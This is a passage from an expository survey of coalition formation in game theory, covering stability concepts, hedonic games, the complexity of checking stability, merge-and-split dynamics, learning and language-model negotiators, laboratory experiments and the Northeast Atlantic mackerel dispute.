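A search of this kind looks for the structure a planner would choose, but self-interested agents may not stay in it. *Stable partitions in coalitional games* (Apt and Radzik, 2006) gives an example with three players. A player alone earns 2, a pair earns 5 and all three together earn 6. The total is highest, at 7, when two players form a pair and the third stays alone. Suppose players 1 and 2 form the pair. However they divide the 5, one of them gets at most 2.5. That player and player 3 then have at most 4.5 between them, but they could earn 5 as a pair. The same argument applies whichever pair forms, so two players always have a reason to leave the best structure.

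Self-interest can also distort the search, because agents who share the work have a reason to report the structure that gives them the highest payoff, or to skip their part. Sandholm and colleagues propose random checks, in which one agent repeats another's search and collects a fine if it finds a better structure than the other reported. If the fine is large enough, agents almost always search honestly and checks are rarely necessary. But someone must be able to enforce the fine and forbid objections to the result.

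### Caring only about one's own group

Hedonic games bring the agents' own preferences back in. Each player ranks the groups she could belong to and does not care how the others group themselves. There is no money to divide, so a hedonic game is a valuation without externalities. Researchers use three main tests of whether a structure will last:

- **Nash stability:** no player would rather stand alone or join another existing group, whether or not that group wants her.
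- **Individual stability:** no player can make such a move without hurting somebody in the group she joins.
- **Core stability:** no set of players would all prefer to form a group of their own.

Nash stability corresponds to the open-membership rule described earlier, and individual stability gives the members of a group a veto over newcomers.

Suppose players 1 and 2 like each other and would rather be alone than with player 3, who wants to join them. The structure 12|3 is core-stable and individually stable, but it is not Nash-stable because player 3 would move in. A structure can also be Nash-stable but not core-stable. In Bloch's example of circular preferences, player 1 most wants to pair with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. Suppose each ranks the other possible pair second, all three together third and standing alone last. All three together is then Nash-stable,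 because a player who left would be alone, but it is not core-stable, because any two players would rather leave as a pair.

No structure is core-stable in this game. Any two players would leave 1|2|3 or 123 to form a pair. From 12|3, player 2 leaves to join player 3, whom she prefers to player 1, and player 3 prefers a pair to being alone. From 23|1, players 3 and 1 pair up for the same reason, and from 13|2, players 1 and 2 do. The grand coalition is still Nash-stable, because Nash stability considers only moves by single players, and a player who leaves by herself ends up alone.

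A Nash-stable partition may not exist even with only two players. If player 2 wants to be with player 1, and player 1 wants to be alone, one of them always wants to move.

### How hard is it to check?

In an additive hedonic game, each player gives every other player a number, positive or negative, and values a group by the sum of the numbers she gives its members. If every two players give each other the same number, a Nash-stable structure exists. In that case, a player who gains by moving raises the total of all payoffs by twice her gain, so the moves must eventually end.

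Without that symmetry, a Nash-stable structure may not exist. Testing a given structure is quick, because it only requires comparing each player's group with the others she could join. Deciding whether a stable structure exists is much harder. *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022) lists this problem as NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Core stability is harder still, because even testing a single structure is difficult. With n players, 2ⁿ − 1 groups might want to break away. It is easy to check whether the members of a given group would gain, but showing that no such group exists may require checking nearly all of them. The 2022 paper proves that the test remains difficult even in a very simple kind of game, in which players sort the others into friends and enemies and care first about having many friends. Gerhard Woeginger had conjectured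 that the test would be easy there. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof of the same result for games in which players also care about their friends' satisfaction.

Deciding whether a core-stable structure exists requires searching the possible structures and testing whether each is core-stable, which is itself difficult. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) explains Woeginger's proof that the existence problem belongs to a harder class than the NP-complete problems.

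All these results concern the worst case as the number of players grows. Ten players can form only 1,023 groups, which a computer can check almost instantly. The results matter more for markets with hundreds of software agents, where nobody may be able to tell whether a group has a reason to leave. A structure might then last only because no group has found a better one.

### When other groups matter again

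A hedonic game cannot represent the public-goods example, because a lone player's payoff there depends on whether the others cooperate. In hedonic games with externalities, players instead rank whole coalition structures. This is Hart and Kurz's setting, since a valuation gives each player such a ranking, so it raises the same problem of predicting what outsiders will do. Abe's work on majority votes, described earlier, uses games of this kind.

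Externalities also make computation harder. In a hedonic game with ten players, each player has to rank the 512 groups that contain her. With externalities, she has to rank 115,975 structures. Sandholm and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds, because a coalition's earnings in one structure no longer determine its earnings in another. In the public-goods example, the first step of their search covers the grand coalition and the three structures with a pair. It gives no information about what the players earn in 1|2|3, so it would miss that structure even if each player earned a thousand there.

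### Merging and splitting

Agents may also reach a coalition structure by small steps, without a central search. In Apt and Radzik's model, several groups may merge if this raises their joint worth, and a group may split if its parts are together worth more than the whole. Each step raises the total worth, and there are only finitely many structures, so the process always stops.

The process may stop before it reaches the best structure. Suppose players 1 and 2 are worth 3 together, and any other group is worth the number of its members. The best structure is 12|3, with a total of 4. But the process cannot leave 13|2, with a total of 3, because neither merging everybody nor splitting the pair raises the total. Letting one player change groups would solve the problem here. With a fourth player, however, the process can even then get stuck at 13|24, where two players have to swap groups at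 once. Apt and Radzik show that larger examples need ever more complicated steps, and they doubt that any simple set of rules always reaches the best structure.

They did find a condition under which every order of steps ends in the same structure, and that structure is also the best one. It has two parts:

- Any two separate sets of players within one of its groups earn more by merging.
- Any set of players drawn from more than one of its groups earns less together than it would if it divided along the lines of those groups.

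In their example, shops hire transport companies. Sharing a company saves money for shops in the same city but loses money for shops in different cities. Suppose shops 1 and 2 are in one city and shops 3 and 4 in another. A group within one city is worth the square of its size, and a mixed group is worth nothing. If the shops start with one contract for each retail chain, in the structure 13|24, the total is 0. Splitting both groups raises it to 4, and merging the shops in each city raises it to 8, in the structure 12|34. Any other order of steps leads to the same structure.

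Apt and Witzel (2007), in *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, extended the result to other ways of comparing structures. For example, a step might be allowed only if nobody involved loses and somebody gains, which suits self-interested players better than requiring the total to rise. A majority vote on each step would not work, because majority preferences can cycle. With three players, payoffs of (2, 3, 0) beat (1, 2, 2), (1, 2, 2) beat (3, 1, 1), and (3, 1, 1) beat (2, 3, 0), each by two votes to one.

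Apt and Witzel's theory assumes that a step does not affect outsiders, so it does not cover the public-goods example. Under its rules, the outcome in that example would depend on how payoffs are compared. If a step only has to raise the total of all payoffs, the players always reach full cooperation. If no participant in a step may lose, the outcome depends on the order of steps. Three single players who merge in one step get 12 each and stay together. If players 2 and 3 merge first, the process stops at 23|1, because player 1 would lose 4 by joining them.

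### Agents that learn to negotiate

In all these procedures a programmer writes the rules of behaviour. Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead had agents learn to negotiate by trial and error. Each agent was a neural network that adjusted its behaviour to raise its own reward.

Five agents had different weights, and a team could win a fixed reward if its members' weights totaled at least 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If any invited agent refused, the game either went to another round or ended with no reward for anyone. This resembles Okada's lottery, with a risk of breakdown in place of discounting. The agents trained on 500,000 games with varying weights and then played with new weights.

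To test how well the agents negotiated, Bachrach and colleagues replaced one of the five with a program that followed a fixed rule. A learning agent earned 0.203 of the reward on average, compared with 0.178 for a program in the same seat that asked for a share proportional to its weight and 0.185 for one that used Shapley values. These figures must be approximate, since five agents who share one reward cannot average more than 0.2 each. The fixed programs were simple, and Bachrach and colleagues expect that a carefully designed one could beat the learning agents.

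Averaged over many games, the agents' rewards were close to their Shapley values. This also held in a second version, in which agents moved around a grid and formed a team by standing in the same area and stating their demands. The match is less impressive because most agents had similar weights and therefore Shapley values near 0.2. Where power was very unequal, strong agents got less than their Shapley values and weak ones got more.

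Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the agents had failed to work out how strong they were. A small network easily learned to calculate Shapley values, and agents given these values as part of their input still divided the reward too equally. The cause must therefore be the protocol or the way agents learn while their opponents are also changing. An equilibrium calculation for one case makes the protocol a less likely cause. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a threshold of 1 and ten rounds, each strong player expects 0.315 in equilibrium, slightly more than her Shapley value of 0.3.

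On the grid, an agent's share also depended on where it started, which the worths of coalitions do not take into account. When the strongest agent started far from the meeting places, its share fell sharply because the others had time to form a team before it arrived.

### Language models as negotiators

Since then, researchers have begun to use language models as players. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six agents, built on three models from 2024, form groups to answer questions. In each round an agent could stay in its group or move. The process ended in a Nash-stable structure in 41.8% of 400 runs when the agents were simply asked about their preferences, and in 73.2% when they were prompted to consider the skills, likely results and coordination costs of each group.

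These percentages measure how consistently the models answered, not how well they chose. Guo and colleagues judged a structure stable if no agent stated a preference for moving. Under their own payoff formula, however, each agent would earn between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and less than 0.2 in any larger group, so the only Nash-stable structure has all six agents alone. Yet one of the runs they describe as stable began with a lone agent joining a pair.

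Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave the models clearer incentives. One model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a menu, and all three voted on it. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests twice under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off, the familiar pattern of two players excluding a third. When all three had to agree, only 2 of 24 passed.

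A follow-up with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows why unanimity failed so often. One of its games had the following payoffs.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The plan the second group requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

A proposer who looks one step ahead offers the last plan, since the second group will reject 33 and everybody will accept the compromise. The model offered the plan that paid it 77, the second group voted no, and the proposer got 41. Only 6 of 60 such games ended in agreement, although the proposer was reminded that it needed three votes. When the menu also stated how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. The proposer still picked its best acceptable plan only 14 times, whereas a player in Rubinstein's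 or Okada's model would always do so.

The voters made no such mistakes. Across both versions, they accepted all 37 offers that helped everybody, and the group that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83. Deciding on a known offer is easier than predicting how somebody else will decide, and bargaining theory assumes players can do both. Ali's games had a fixed menu and one final offer, and the same model played every role, so they don't show how models would do in longer talks or against different opponents.

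*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer talks in more than 1,100 games of conquest in which players could make alliances but not enforce them. Language models accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, while human players accepted 56.3%. The models also kept their word more often. Prompts that changed how the models negotiated raised their share of wins from 22.2% to 32.7%.

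## What people do in the laboratory: experiments on coalition formation, 2005–2026

Economists have also had people play these games, usually students in groups of three or four who are paid according to their points. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so a failed prediction cannot result from a wrong estimate of what a coalition earns.

### Leaving somebody out

*Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (Okada and Riedl, working paper 1999, journal version 2005) tested whether people choose the most productive group. One of three players proposed a division to one or both of the others. If anyone invited refused, nobody earned anything. A pair could earn between 70% and 93.3% of what all three could earn together, and the player left out got nothing.

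A large majority of proposers invited only one of the other two players. This wasted between 5% and 20% of the money and left between a sixth and almost a third of the subjects with nothing, where a third is the most that pairs can exclude. If everyone cared only about money, proposers would invite both of the others, because responders would accept any positive amount and the proposer could keep almost everything, like Ray and Vohra's ringleader.

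Okada and Riedl attribute this to responders who punish unfair offers and proposers who expect them to. Suppose all three players can earn 100 together, a pair can earn v, and every responder refuses any offer below r. The proposer keeps 100 − 2r with two partners and v − r with one, so she prefers a pair if r is more than 100 − v. That threshold is 6.7 for the most productive pair and 30 for the least productive. This fits the finding in Okada and Riedl's published article that most proposers chose a pair when the value of a pair was relatively high.

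In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) let players continue bargaining after a refusal. Two players could share 260 points and three could share 300. A lottery picked the first proposer and, after each refusal, picked the next from the other two players. In this version, 54 subjects played 20 rounds, with new groups each time. Of the 360 groups, 282 formed a pair and 77 formed the grand coalition. Bargaining theory predicts a pair, which earns 130 points per head against 100 for the trio. The grand coalition was more common in the first round, but 94% of groups formed a pair in the last five.

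Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, let players bargain without a fixed protocol. For five minutes, any player could propose any coalition that included her, and a coalition formed once all its members accepted. The 360 students played ten games, with 120 groups per game. A single player was always worth 0 and the grand coalition 120, while the worth of the pairs varied. In four games, players 1 and 2 could also earn 120 as a pair, so leaving out player 3 did not reduce the total payoff. The table shows the other six games.

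| Worth of 12, 13 and 23 | Core | Groups that formed 123, out of 120 | Of these, in the core | Of these, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 70 | empty | 26 | – | 6 |
| 100, 90, 50 | one division | 31 | 1 | 8 |
| 100, 90, 30 | larger | 31 | 6 | 4 |
| 90, 70, 50 | larger | 63 | 37 | 13 |
| 90, 70, 30 | larger | 51 | 32 | 12 |
| 70, 50, 30 | largest | 109 | 109 | 69 |

Shinoda and Funaki conclude that a non-empty core strongly encourages full cooperation. The worth-per-head condition from the bargaining models, that no pair earns more per head than the trio, explains the pattern at least as well. It holds only in the last game, which is also the only one where nearly everybody joined. But the last game is also the only one with an equal split in the core, so the increase in cooperation could equally come from a preference for equal shares.

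In the games in the second to fifth rows of the table, an equal split lies outside the core, so the two predictions differ. Of the 176 groups that formed the grand coalition in these games, 76 agreed on a division in the core and 37 split the 120 equally. Another 55 chose a division outside the core that no coalition could beat by splitting its own worth equally. Reinhard Selten proposed this weaker test in 1972. The results suggest that people compare their shares with what they could get elsewhere, but mainly consider simple alternatives.

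Subjects also overlook some alternatives. When players 1 and 2 formed a pair, player 2 sometimes gave player 1 so much that player 2 would have earned more from an equal split with player 3. Players 2 and 3 seldom formed a pair, and the subjects seem to have stopped considering that option.

### Dividing the gains

Bargaining models are less successful at predicting shares. Consider what a patient, selfish player should accept in Funaki and colleagues' game. If she refuses, she has a one-in-two chance of proposing next, and a one-in-four chance that the other new proposer invites her. The smallest share w that she should accept therefore satisfies

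w = ½(260 − w) + ¼w,

which gives w = 104 and leaves 156 for the proposer. In the first round, few pairs split equally. By the last round, more than 80% did, at 130 each. Experience moved the subjects towards the predicted coalition and away from the predicted division.

Tremewan and Vanberg (2016), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, describe a larger gap between theory and behaviour in an experiment by Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey. A lottery picked a proposer in each round, and the previous division stayed in force if the new proposal failed. In one equilibrium of that game, each proposer takes everything, but most actual agreements were equal or nearly equal splits among two or three players.

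An equal split within a pair doesn't show that people want equality for everybody. Funaki and colleagues tested this by giving each player 100 extra points in every outcome. A pair then had 460 to share, the player left out got 100, and a trio had 600. This shouldn't affect the choices of people who care only about their own money, since every outcome improves by the same amount. But the 54 subjects in this version formed pairs in 95% of cases, compared with 78% in the first version. They were apparently more willing to exclude somebody who would still get something. Concern for the outsider faded with experience, however, and pairs formed in 94% of cases in the last five rounds of the first version.

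*Group Identity and Coalition Formation* uses another method to separate preferences from bargaining power. In its coalition game, two players belong to a majority and one to a minority. The subjects also played a dictator game, in which one person divides the money and nobody can refuse, so bargaining power cannot affect the result. Majority players still gave the minority player less than they gave each other, which is evidence of a preference. A separate two-player bargaining game gave some evidence that minority players also had less bargaining power.

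### How far ahead people look

Abe, Funaki and Shinoda tested foresight in *Invitation Games* (2021), where 90 students decided whether to join a coalition. A player who joined earned 30 points if she liked the resulting group and 0 if she did not. A player who stayed out earned 15. Everyone knew which groups the others liked.

In one game, player 1 liked only being in the coalition alone, player 2 liked only a coalition of players 1 and 2, and player 3 liked only a coalition of all three. They decided in that order whether to join. If players 1 and 2 both joined, player 3 would too, and player 2 would get 0. Player 2 should therefore stay out, so player 1 can safely join and earn 30. Only 8 of the 30 people in the role of player 1 joined.

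The other 22 may also have seen this. If player 1 joins, they get 0 when player 2 mistakenly joins too, so joining is better on average only if player 2 is more likely than not to reason correctly. Some second players did make mistakes, although third players, who had nobody left to predict, almost always chose correctly. The first movers also did much better in a game where they liked every group that included them and did not have to predict anyone's choice.

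Tremewan and Vanberg studied foresight when agreements can change at any moment. Their 72 subjects played the majority game 20 times in groups of three. The players shared 12 points for every second in which at least two of them agreed on a division, and each game ended after 30 seconds of agreement. This design is close to a live version of the endless cycle of offers described at the start.

In the last ten rounds, the subjects spent 66% of the time in agreements that gave one player nothing, and an equal split between two players lasted only two seconds on average. When such a split ended, the next agreement paired the former outsider with one of the two players in about 58% of cases. An equal split among all three lasted more than six seconds on average. Deals did not even out over time, as all three players ended with at least a quarter of the points in only 45% of games, and in 15%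 of games somebody ended with less than a twelfth.

The subjects seldom accepted an immediate loss. In the last ten rounds, 78% of those who accepted a proposal received at least as many points per second as before. Tremewan and Vanberg used the observed moves to estimate what each position was worth over a longer period. By these estimates, the short-sighted choice was also the best one in the long term, except for a player with 11 of the 12 points, who could gain slightly by settling for 10.

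The same experiment tests the bargaining models' assumption that strategies are stationary. In the first ten rounds, each tempting offer that a player's partner had turned down made the player about six percentage points less likely to accept an offer herself. This estimate controls for the fact that some people accept fewer offers than others. In the last ten rounds, the effect almost disappeared. Stationary strategies therefore describe experienced players better than beginners, at least in a fast game among strangers.

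People also seem to foresee some kinds of renegotiation. *Too Big to Prevail* considers coalitions whose members can renegotiate how to divide the payoff after the coalition forms. A strong member could then demand more, so the others have reason to choose a weaker partner. The experiment confirmed that a player can lose by being too strong.

*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* covers 242 online groups of three, whose members had 4, 3 and 2 votes and needed 5 to win. Any two members could win together, so all three were equally strong despite their different numbers of votes. People who scored higher on a measure of perspective-taking did better, but encouraging perspective-taking in half of the groups did not help. Training people to consider others' positions may therefore be harder than finding people who already do so.

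### Changing the rules

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An experiment on the Nash program*, tested two of the games designed to lead to the Shapley value. One is a version of Hart and Mas-Colell's game in which a proposer whose offer fails must leave. In the other, by Eyal Winter, players take turns stating how much they want for joining a coalition. The offer game led to more cooperation, but when everyone cooperated, the demand game gave divisions closer to the players' strength.

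In *An experimental Nash program* (2023), the same researchers removed the fixed order of moves. Players could make and change offers or demands at any time for at least five minutes, and some groups could also send messages. Altogether, 520 students played the same four games in groups of four, under one of six procedures. The table shows how often all four cooperated, counting a group of three as full cooperation in the one game where the fourth player contributes nothing.

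| Procedure | Offers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of moves | 62% | 40% |
| Free timing | 69% | 70% |
| Free timing and messages | 79% | 76% |

Theory predicts 100% in the first row. One reason for the shortfall is that these games favor whoever moves first. In one of the four games, the players can earn 100 together, and in theory the first mover gets 40 or 50 of it, depending on who that is. The others often refuse such a division, and under the rules nobody can improve it. With free timing, first proposals were no more successful, but players could adjust them. The benefit of free timing was modest for offers, and in two of the four games the difference was not statistically reliable.

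Chessa and colleagues also compared how a proposal's distance from the Shapley value and its distance from an equal split affected agreement. When players made demands freely, moving a proposal 10 points further from an equal split lowered the chance of full cooperation by 7 percentage points without messages and by 11 with them, but moving it further from the Shapley value did not. When players made offers freely, both distances affected agreement.

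*The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012) tested a different way of transferring power, in which three players voted to make one of them their agent, who then divided the money without needing anyone's consent. Shinoda and Funaki later used the same ten games, and report that nearly all of the groups in the 2012 experiment formed the grand coalition and more than half of these split the money equally. With free bargaining, only 367 of Shinoda and Funaki's 1,200 groups formed it.

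The voting rule may not be the only reason. The 2012 groups kept the same members and roles in every round, so an agent who took too much could expect the others to retaliate. Shinoda and Funaki also kept some groups together, and this alone made no significant difference. Letting fixed groups exchange messages did raise cooperation, and some players used the messages to plan future rounds. But Shinoda and Funaki's fixed groups changed roles and games every round, which made it harder to reward or punish a particular player than in the 2012 experiment.

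*Invitation Games* gives the most direct comparison between simultaneous announcements, as in Hart and Kurz's model, and sequential moves. The same students played ten games under both rules. Total earnings were higher in all ten when they moved in turn, by 4 to 52 percentage points of the maximum. In one game, everyone liked only the grand coalition. When the players chose at the same time, each risked joining alone and getting 0. When they moved in turn, the second player could see whether the first had joined, and the third could complete the group knowing that it would form. The experiment did not test bargaining, because the players could not make offers or choose between several groups.

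### When outsiders benefit

In these games, unlike the public-goods example, a player who stays out gains nothing from the cooperation of others. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, tests coalitions that do benefit outsiders. Few players joined when members had to choose contributions that took full account of the benefits to one another, as they do in the public-goods example. This agrees with the theory that predicts small environmental treaties.

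Governments face a similar problem with mackerel fishing in the Northeast Atlantic. One fleet may catch the fish that another leaves in the sea, so a country outside an agreement can gain when the others limit their catch. Between 1999 and 2009, the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch and how to share it. From 2010, these three and Iceland disputed the shares.

Hougaard, Jensen and Smilgins, in *The Northeast Atlantic Mackerel Crisis*, used a statistical model of the fishery to estimate what each coalition would earn, then asked which coalitions would be internally stable. Internal stability explained only part of what the countries did.

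Toumasatos and Steinshamn (2017), in *Coalition formation with externalities*, modelled the same fishery with a partition function. Players first form coalitions under a fixed rule, and each coalition then fishes to maximise the present value of its profits. When the United Kingdom leaves the European Union, the number of players rises from four to five and the number of possible coalition structures from 15 to 52. The countries have experienced only a few of these structures.

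A model fitted to data in this way can show whether the estimated profits gave a country a reason to leave an agreement, and how much the answer changes with different estimates. It can also give figures for untried agreements, but there are no catch records to check them against. If the model predicts wrongly, the cause may be the estimated profits, the assumed rule for forming coalitions, or aims other than profit, such as protecting fishing jobs.

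A correct prediction can also fit more than one model. In the public-goods example, a pair with one player outside is stable under both model γ and model δ, so seeing two countries cooperate while a third stays out would not show which assumption the governments were making about deserted partners.
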